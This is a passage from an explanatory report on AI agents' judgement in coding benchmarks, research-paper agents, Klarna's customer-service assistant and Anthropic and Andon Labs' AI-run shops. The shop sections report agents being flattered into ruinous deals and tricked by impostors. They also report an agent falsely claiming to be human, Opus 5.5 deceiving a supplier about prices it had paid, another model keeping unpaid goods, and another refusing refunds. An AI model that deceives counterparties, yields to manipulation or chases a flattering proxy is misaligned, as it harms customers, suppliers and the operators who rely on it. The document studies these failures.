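METR had found a larger gap in August 2025. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from stdlib-js and Hypothesis, a testing library for Python. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

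Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two were hard to read or maintain. One was missing part of the core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, while the tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The repair estimates are rough and come from people who don't work on the projects, but they suggest that the agent had done a good part of the job.

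The difference between "none" and "about half" doesn't show that agents improved that much in seven months. The human solutions in the earlier study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later one. METR also asked maintainers in the later study to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing changes from the earlier study. Both studies used large projects with strict standards, and someone writing a script to rename photos would probably have been happy with most of this code.

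### Newer models, and changes that people did merge

The closest thing to a repetition with 2026 models is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which more than 20 maintainers helped build. For each task, a maintainer wrote the criteria for an acceptable change and marked some as "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed any of them. A change that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

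In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The next-best model in its comparison table, Grok 4.7, scored 28.6%. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what the instructions and the existing code imply. If a prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring function, the agent should fix both.

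These scores are not comparable with METR's merge rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* distinguishes the score from the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that clear every blocker. A passing attempt can still lose points for minor faults, so the pass rate can't be lower than the average score, and Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts. Cognition also chose difficult tasks, and tests and a language model graded the attempts. The grading could contain errors like those Mahmoud and colleagues found in other rubrics, though the maintainers tested their criteria with bad solutions designed to trick them before using them.

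Projects accept agents' changes much more often in everyday use. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merge 84.3% of the pull requests from Claude, 73.5% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those from Devin.

A merge can be weaker evidence here than in METR's study that the agent's own code was acceptable. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that projects merge most changes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that a person first revises nearly half of those. This fits METR's result quite well, because if about half of the first attempts need more work and somebody does it, most of them can still be merged.

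### Had anyone told the agent?

A coding agent whose change is rejected may have lacked information rather than judgement, like a new employee who formats a report wrongly because nobody showed him the template.

OpenAI reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some of their tests require details that the prompt never mentions, so they fail working code and can make scores too low. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes, which can make scores too high.

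A plausible explanation for many of METR's rejections is that nobody told the agents what each maintainer cared about. But the agents could have learned much of this themselves. METR checked the tasks in its 2025 study and concluded that they required no private knowledge, because both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public. A careful newcomer would look at how the neighbouring functions handle tests and documentation, and do the same.

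FrontierCode goes further and includes the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style in the prompt. Models still failed many of the tasks. In June, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

One task shows what guidelines can leave out. The agent had to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. Lu and colleagues report that this violated one of the blockers.

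The maintainer could have prevented the mistake by adding a sentence to the prompt, but he would have had to foresee it, and the next task would need a different sentence. Seeing why the function exists and working out what follows from that is close to what people mean by judgement in programming. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without written standards, and then with one round of a maintainer's comments. METR's studies didn't include this comparison.

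### A research paper with the marking criteria attached

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did tell their agents that reviewers would apply the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors to answer each question in a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

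The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete, typeset papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors then reviewed the papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but thought the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported.

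The agent tried six approaches to the question about tables and discarded them all within 14 hours, when it still had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents had received similar criticism before they finished. Each could send its draft for review to a separate copy of the model, which was given only the paper and the review form. For the paper on tables, that reviewer objected that six failed statistics don't prove the general claim, and it never recommended acceptance in any round. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach.

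The model seems to have knowledge that it fails to use, since it could state the decisive objection as a reviewer but did not act on it as an author. The reviewer may have been less perceptive than this suggests, because it mixed the serious objections with many minor ones. Both papers were also bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards a negative result when a person would have asked for more time or given up. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of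 the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Some of the agents' mistakes were not failures of judgement. Both main papers ran onto a tenth page, although the agents knew the limit was nine. A program could check that rule in a second, and the conference would have rejected the papers unread for breaking it. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions over several days of work. The agents' decision to give up on a promising idea after one small experiment is harder to explain that way. They had the criteria, time and criticism they needed, and the team's members still disagree about whether to call what was missing judgement, creativity or reasoning.

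## Customer service: routine requests and the hand-over to a person

In customer service, an AI system's reply goes straight to the customer, who is often the only person to read it, so the company has to decide in advance which requests the system may handle alone and when a person should take over. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments.

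### Klarna's first month

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its new assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The company said this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. According to *Klarna*, OpenAI's page promoting the project, customers resolved their requests in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and were as satisfied as they were with human agents. The page also says that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, which it attributes to greater accuracy.

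The page doesn't explain how Klarna measured any of this, and both companies had a commercial interest in reporting good results. The earlier 11 minutes also can't all have been one agent's undivided work. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 6.7 million minutes, or just under 3 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Some of the 11 minutes was probably waiting, or time when the agent was also serving someone else. Customers benefit from a shorter wait, but that part of the gain doesn't depend on how well the assistant answers.

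By June 2025, Klarna was claiming that its assistant handled about 1.3 million interactions a month and did the work of 800 agents, according to Crowdfund Insider's *BNPL Fintech Klarna Opens Direct Line to CEO, Powered by AI* (2025). The same calculation now gives about 6 minutes per conversation. The assistant may have taken on longer cases, or Klarna may have changed how it counts.

### Why the job suits automation

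Most people who write to a payment company want to know where their refund is, move a payment date or report that they have sent something back. Suppose a customer asks about a refund for a jacket. The assistant identifies the type of request, looks up the order and checks whether the shop has registered the return. If it has, the assistant issues the refund or gives the date the money will arrive. If it hasn't, the assistant pauses the bill and explains what happens next.

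Handling routine customer requests is close to a structured task. Nearly all requests are of a known type, the facts are in the company's records, and the assistant is allowed to take only a few actions. The company also gets quick feedback, since it knows within minutes how long a conversation took and within days whether the customer wrote again.

None of these measures is a verifier in the strict sense, because none checks whether the answer was right. Suppose a customer returned two jackets in one parcel and the shop registered only one. The assistant sees a completed return, confirms a refund for one jacket and closes the conversation in 90 seconds. A week later, the customer notices the refund is $60 short but decides the money isn't worth another conversation. Klarna would record a short conversation and no repeat enquiry, just as if the assistant had solved the problem.

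Satisfaction scores can catch some of these cases, but only if the customer answers the survey and knows that the reply was wrong. The scores are also hard to compare with those of human agents. Customers could still choose a live agent in 2024, as Euronews (2024) reported, and those with complicated problems probably did so more often. If the assistant mostly got the easy cases, equal satisfaction might mean that it handled them worse than a person would have. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar requests to the assistant or to a person.

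### What changed in 2025

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in February 2025 that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. In May he told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised its service, and that this had lowered quality. Fortune (2025) reported both remarks, along with his view that investing in human support was the way forward. Klarna was testing a scheme in which its own staff log in and work remotely. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped these staff would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents.

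In the same month, Klarna reported that customer satisfaction had remained steady after the assistant's introduction. It also said that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction in the first quarter of 2025, down from $0.32 two years earlier, as CX Dive (2025), a trade publication, reported. (The earlier figure dates from a year before the assistant's launch, so other changes may explain part of the saving.)

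Steady satisfaction is hard to reconcile with lower quality, and the public statements don't resolve the conflict. The satisfaction scores may have missed a real decline, as they would in the case of the jackets. Or Siemiatkowski may have been thinking of something other than the assistant's answers, such as how hard it was to reach a person.

Reports about Klarna's staffing do not support the popular story that it sacked 700 agents, discovered that its chatbot lacked human qualities and had to hire people again. Siemiatkowski told CBS News in 2024 that the roughly 800 people Klarna laid off in 2022 included no customer service agents. Several thousand human agents also went on working in customer service throughout, as heise online's *After AI offensive* points out. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* attributes Klarna's change of course to the chatbot's difficulty with situations that needed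 judgement, empathy and problem-solving, but the remarks it reports from Siemiatkowski concern only cost and quality.

So Klarna is weaker evidence for the common claim about AI than its fame suggests. Siemiatkowski's own explanation is that the company paid too much attention to cost, an easily measured proxy. That could have lowered quality even in a service run entirely by people.

Klarna kept the assistant. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* quotes posts in which he said an "always human" initiative gave staff more time for difficult requests and complaints.

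Klarna's 2026 figures cover the whole company and probably leave out outsourced agents, so they can't be used to tell how much customer service people still do. In February, the company reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski expects headcount to drop from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mainly because the company won't replace people who leave. He says that jobs built on "human connection" will remain, but his examples are employees who look after large retailers such as Nike.

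### Four ways to reach a person

Klarna's promise of a person for anyone who asks is one of several hand-over mechanisms, and a company can use them all at once.

The simplest hand-over rule is based on topic. The company lists subjects that always go to a person, such as fraud, a death or a threat of legal action. A classifier, which may be a small language model, labels each message with a topic. If the topic is on the list, the software transfers the conversation, regardless of what the assistant might have replied.

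With a confidence threshold, the software scores how likely the assistant is to handle each case correctly, and a person takes over when the score falls below a number the company has chosen. The score may come from the classifier, from a second model that reads the draft reply, or from the assistant's own stated confidence.

A customer can also ask for a person, by pressing a button or saying so. This works well for people who know something has gone wrong and can find the button, but it doesn't help a customer who believes a wrong answer.

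Finally, the company can leave the decision to the model. It gives the assistant a transfer tool and tells it to use the tool for cases it can't resolve. The assistant then has to identify such a case during the conversation and transfer it.

Only this last mechanism requires the model to recognise the limits of its own competence. The others depend on a list of topics that an employee wrote, a threshold that a manager chose, or a customer who loses patience and asks for a person. A service can therefore hand over cases sensibly even if its model would have tried to answer all of them. Models are often poor at estimating their own chances of success and at declining questions they can't answer, so a company has good reason to add the other mechanisms.

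However the transfer starts, the person who takes over needs the conversation so far and the records the assistant consulted. Without them, the customer has to start again, and the new person may repeat the assistant's mistake.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold trades wrong answers against needless transfers, which are cases that the assistant would have handled correctly. Suppose a company tests its assistant on 1,000 past conversations whose correct outcome it knows. The scores and mistakes (invented for this example) look like this:

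- 600 conversations score 0.9 or higher, and the assistant gets 12 of them wrong.
- 250 score from 0.7 up to 0.9, with 25 wrong.
- 100 score from 0.5 up to 0.7, with 30 wrong.
- 50 score below 0.5, with 30 wrong.

Each transfer costs $4 in staff time, and each wrong answer costs an average of $20 in refunds, further enquiries and lost customers. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that human agents always answer correctly.

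| Transfer when the score is below | Transfers | Needless transfers | Wrong answers given | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 0 | 97 | $1,940 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 67 | $1,540 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 90 | 37 | $1,340 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 315 | 12 | $1,840 |

The cheapest choice is 0.7, although 90 of its 150 transfers are needless. In general, a transfer is worth its cost when

$$p_{\text{wrong}} > \frac{\text{cost of a transfer}}{\text{cost of a wrong answer}}$$

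Here the ratio is 4/20, or 20%. The conversations that score between 0.5 and 0.7 go wrong 30% of the time, so they should go to a person. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 go wrong 10% of the time, so the assistant should keep them. If a wrong answer cost $60, the ratio would fall to about 7%, and the best threshold in the table would be 0.9, at $2,320. A company might reasonably set a higher threshold for questions about debt than for questions about delivery dates.

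Whether the threshold saves money depends on how well the score separates wrong answers from correct ones. If the score were unrelated to the assistant's mistakes, transferring 150 conversations would catch about 15 wrong answers, compared with 60 in the example. The total cost would be about $2,250, which is more than the cost with no threshold.

The company also has to estimate how much a wrong answer costs, and it can easily set the figure too low. The man who gave up on his second jacket cost the company nothing that month. If his case isn't marked as wrong in the test data either, the calculation will produce a lower threshold than customers would want.

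Even a good score leaves some confident mistakes, such as the 12 in the top group. These may include unusual cases that resemble ordinary ones. For example, a woman might ask to postpone a payment and mention that her former partner opened the account in her name. A classifier might correctly label this as a request for a new payment date, with 97% confidence. The assistant could then move the date and leave her with a debt that may not be hers. A fraud rule might also miss her message, because she never uses the word "fraud". An experienced agent would probably notice the remark about her former partner and stop before moving the date.

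### Does the assistant fail the same way every time?

A benchmark can test an assistant more directly than satisfaction scores do. It can supply a simulated customer, a set of company rules and a small database of orders, then check whether the right entries have changed by the end of the conversation. This check works at least for requests that should end in a particular action.

Running each test several times helps show whether an assistant's failures are spread across all requests or concentrated in a few types, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 90% of all attempts. If it has the same 90% chance on every request, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. But if it always succeeds on nine types of request and always fails on the tenth, it will succeed all eight times on 90% of requests.

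These two assistants need different ways to hand requests over to a person. Sending every request of the tenth type to a person can remove all of the second assistant's errors. No rule based on topic would help the first assistant, because its mistakes can occur in any type of request. It could also give different answers to two customers with the same problem, which a company may find harder to defend than a consistent mistake.

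### When a person keeps the conversation

AI can also suggest replies to a human agent, who decides whether to use them. In 2023, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied such a tool among 5,179 customer support agents. According to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), they found that it raised productivity, improved customer sentiment and reduced the number of agents who quit. The tool helped newer and less skilled agents most and did little for the most skilled and experienced.

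This may be because the suggestions gave newcomers what good agents already knew. If so, the study shows that AI can spread ordinary expertise, which is valuable in a job that many people soon leave. It doesn't show what happens when the assistant answers alone, without an agent who can ignore a poor suggestion about the woman and her former partner.

A more recent field experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), studied suggestions to service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In a survey of the staff, 77% agreed or strongly agreed that the suggestions made them faster, and 64% that the suggestions were of good quality. The gap was wider among those who strongly agreed, at 50% for speed and 28% for quality. These are opinions, and staff may notice speed more easily than quality, but the answers suggest that a tool can save time even for people who don't think its suggestions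 are especially good.

### Who checks the answers?

A human agent who reads every suggestion from an AI assistant also checks it. Letting the assistant answer alone saves this labour. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that such checking is becoming the scarce resource. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation. The cost of verification rises when feedback takes longer to arrive and when experts who can judge the work become scarcer and more expensive. For some tasks, checking may be technically possible but cost more than it is worth.

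Despite this, Catalini and his colleagues expect competition to push companies into using AI unchecked, so that hidden risks build up.

Reading all 2.3 million conversations from Klarna's first month, at one minute each, would take about 38,000 hours, or 240 people working full time for the month. That is a third as many as the 700 agents whose work the assistant was supposedly doing. Reading a random sample of 1% would take only two or three people. If one conversation in a thousand contained a serious error, the sample would include about 23 such conversations, enough to reveal a pattern. But a situation that came up once in 100,000 conversations would affect 23 customers a month, and the sample would most likely include none of them.

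Companies had this problem before AI, since no supervisor reads every conversation a human agent has. Customers also catch some mistakes themselves, because most notice when a refund doesn't arrive. The economists' argument is strongest for mistakes that a customer can't see, or sees only months later. It also rests on a theoretical model, and nobody has yet measured how much hidden risk customer service has accumulated.

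A company could have a second model read all the conversations. Catalini and his colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut", according to Seb Murray's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. Two systems that share assumptions can make the same mistakes, so their agreement may give false confidence. A second model could still catch other kinds of error, such as a reply that promises a refund when the database shows none.

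The economists also worry about where future checkers will come from, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over many of the entry-level tasks they used to learn on. Murray reports that, according to research the economists cite, employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. That figure covers many occupations and doesn't show that AI caused the fall. In customer service, the concern is that new agents will start with difficult cases without first having handled many ordinary refunds.

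## A shop run by a language model

A shopkeeper's earlier decisions affect later ones, whereas a customer service assistant handles each request separately, usually within minutes. A shop that overpays for stock on Monday still has to sell it on Friday, and when one customer gets a discount, the others soon hear about it. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, let a model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run.

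### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius, as the staff called the agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius could search the web, email suppliers, change the prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. They also acted as the wholesalers, without telling Claudius.

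The agent decided everything else, including what to sell, how much to charge and how to answer customers. A computer can read the shop's bank balance, so in one sense the result is verifiable. But the balance reflects weeks of decisions and doesn't show which of them were good.

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual products that customers requested, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, took up a suggestion to sell special items by pre-order, and refused requests for harmful goods. But it lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

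The most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought a large batch and sold them at a loss.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free items, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When an employee told it that they made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

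On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it wrote that it might look for another restocking service and that it had signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It stopped claiming to be human after noting down an imaginary meeting at which security explained the whole thing as an April Fool's joke.

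Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. It attributes many of the other mistakes to poor tools and instructions, and suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. A single mistake could have several of these causes.

### Fifty dollars of credit for one dollar

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1.

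A customer whom the report calls Mark found nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, Ben, asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. When Ben told it to do the maths correctly, it apologised, worked out that he wanted $50,000 of credit, and called the deal an incredible investment. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. After that and $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 left.

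A competent shopkeeper would see some attractions in an offer like Ben's, because a small business can use cash in advance and a customer with credit is likely to come back. She would also see that credit is a debt the shop has to repay in goods. If the goods for $50 of credit cost the shop $30, it loses $29 each time it sells that credit for $1, and $29,000 on a thousand sales. She would wonder why Ben was so keen, and might instead offer $55 of credit for $50, with a limit per customer.

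The price, the number of credits and the total were all in the same short conversation, so lost context can't explain much here. The agent also got the multiplication right, so a better calculator wouldn't have helped. Lack of experience is a little more plausible, but it doesn't take years in retail to know that a shop can't sell fifty dollars for one dollar.

The agent had this knowledge too. When someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, it sent Andon Labs an urgent message comparing costs of about $493,000 with revenue of $40, and it later cancelled the orders. This is a sign that it had not used that knowledge when deciding to place them.

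The agent probably failed to use what it knew because it had been trained to please. At a customer's request, it was starting every message with scores for that customer's "trust" and "business", and Ben got ten out of ten for both. Andon Labs thinks it was paying more attention to these scores than to profit. In effect, the customers had given it a proxy measure that rose whenever it agreed with them. Reminders of the profit goal, from staff or well-meaning customers, helped the agents return to it, which fits this explanation. But nobody ran the same shop with a model trained differently, so the evidence that training caused the mistake is indirect.

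### New tools, a checklist and a chief executive

Anthropic reported on the shop's second phase in another post called *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the old model. Claudius now had software to track customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory list always showed what the shop had paid for each item.

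Anthropic also required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before answering a request. In the first phase, it had often replied straight away with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new procedure meant higher prices and longer waits for customers, but the quotes were more realistic.

Two other agents joined the business. Clothius designed and sold custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls, many of them at a decent profit. Seymour Cash became chief executive, with the job of setting targets and approving financial decisions.

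The shop did much better, expanding to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks the required checks were among its most effective changes, but that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied, and it denied over a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the full price each time. Cash also got a subtraction wrong in a message about the quarterly target, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

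### Was it the model or the procedures?

The profit figures can't settle this, because too much changed at once. Anthropic switched models twice while adding tools and rewriting the instructions. Employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit.

Displaying the purchase price removes one cause of selling at a loss, even if the model's judgement hasn't improved. The required check works in a similar way, because Claudius has to look up the cost every time, whether or not it notices that a quote is risky.

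A supervisor helps only if it catches mistakes the shopkeeper misses. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiment had a similar problem, since a grader that accepts half-finished answers can't train another model to finish them. A chief executive running on a different model, or a simple program that rejected any price below cost, might have done better.

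Procedures also prevent only the problems that someone anticipated. A rule against selling credit below its face value would have stopped Ben, but not the people who copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile. Andon Labs reports that they persuaded an agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names in Slack, so it couldn't tell the impostors from the real employee. That was a failure of the tools, but the agent should have been suspicious of a $5 price even if the real employee had asked for it. No order went out, because a person still had to approve the purchase.

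Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. Futurism describes a version with a shop agent and a chief executive agent. It started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were trying to get things for free, so this was a much harder test than an ordinary week in an office. The result suggests that the second phase's better results depended partly on who the customers were.

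### A real shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent based on Claude models, in charge. Luna had a budget of $100,000, chose the goods and interviewed about 20 job applicants. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) recounts how Luna handled an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

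Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Months later, staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lost context explains this case much better than it explains the Happy Hour, since a reminder to look for the policy was enough to change the decision.

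But Luna remained lenient even when it had the facts. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue".

Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human manager would have dismissed the first employee much sooner. He may be right, though some managers also put off firing people, and no human ran a similar shop for comparison. By mid-September the shop wasn't yet profitable, but it was less than six months old and paid $7,500 a month in rent, so the lack of profit is weak evidence of Luna's ability.

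Andon Labs has also begun letting models think up and run their own online businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* includes a seller of same-day funeral programmes, with 2 sales and a loss of $503, and a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up, with 4 sales and a loss of $177. New businesses often lose money at first, so judging whether these results are bad would require a comparison with human founders.

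### A simulated year

Models are easier to compare in a simulation, because they can all start with the same shop and tools. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether agents could carry out a long series of simple tasks. Every model broke down in some runs, and the breakdowns had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so running out of memory couldn't be the whole explanation.

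Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location, finds suppliers by email and decides what to stock. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the average final bank balance over several runs.

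The table gives some results from September 2026, taken from that leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average final balance, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |
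| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

A better model alone can make a large difference. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 ran the same simulated business, and only the newer one made a substantial profit. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and showed no sign of getting worse. The length of a run now seems to be much less of an obstacle than it was in early 2025.

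Models don't always get better at running a shop as they improve at other tasks, though. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score on FrontierCode 2.0, the coding benchmark with maintainers' criteria, but it made less money than Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. That is an estimate of what is possible, not an average of what people earned when they tried it.

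The newest models misbehave in almost the opposite way to Claudius. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

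Language models are therefore not inherently too generous. The agent in the simulation is told that only its final bank balance counts, which may explain part of the change. Newer training and the absence of real colleagues asking for favours may also contribute.

These results also make the score harder to interpret. An agent can raise its bank balance by lying to a supplier or by refusing a refund that a customer deserves. This year's balance is a proxy for how well a shop is run, and a good shopkeeper would also think about honesty, the law and her reputation. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of this kind, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, so it also scores separate parts of the operation.

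### Professional work with a complete brief

Models do much better at professional tasks that come with full instructions. OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of such tasks, in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting, wrote assignments based on their own work and attached the files needed to complete them. A model and a professional each produce the required document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts in the field then compare the two without knowing who made which.

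When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The company has an interest in these results, and ties count as successes. A slightly worse spreadsheet and a disastrous one also count as the same kind of loss, although a single disastrous decision can ruin a shop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims "unmatched" judgement in professional work, but it is a product announcement.

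GDPval is still strong evidence against the view that models lack judgement altogether. A lawyer drafting a memo has to decide which arguments matter and how much to say about each, with no rule for ranking them. Experts in the field often find the model's choices at least as good as the lawyer's.

The shop differs from the assignments in GDPval in several ways that could make judgement harder. In GDPval, somebody has already defined the job and gathered the material. The model delivers one piece of work and doesn't have to deal with the consequences or argue with customers over the price.

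Incomplete instructions do seem to hurt performance. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI tested it on shortened versions of the GDPval assignments that left out some of the context. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees the same weakness in a much newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback has been negative.

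Claudius's instructions left a lot out too, but that can't explain all of its record. Its goal was clear enough that it should have accepted $100 for a $15 drink without more detailed instructions. Pressure from customers probably explains more of the losses. By the second phase, Claudius was much better at ordinary business with people acting in good faith, but people who set out to trick it still often succeeded.

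One case is hard to explain by any of these conditions. During the second phase, an engineer asked whether the shop would set a price now for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of its suppliers' price range. If onions cost more in January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, he would pay the shop. A colleague pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

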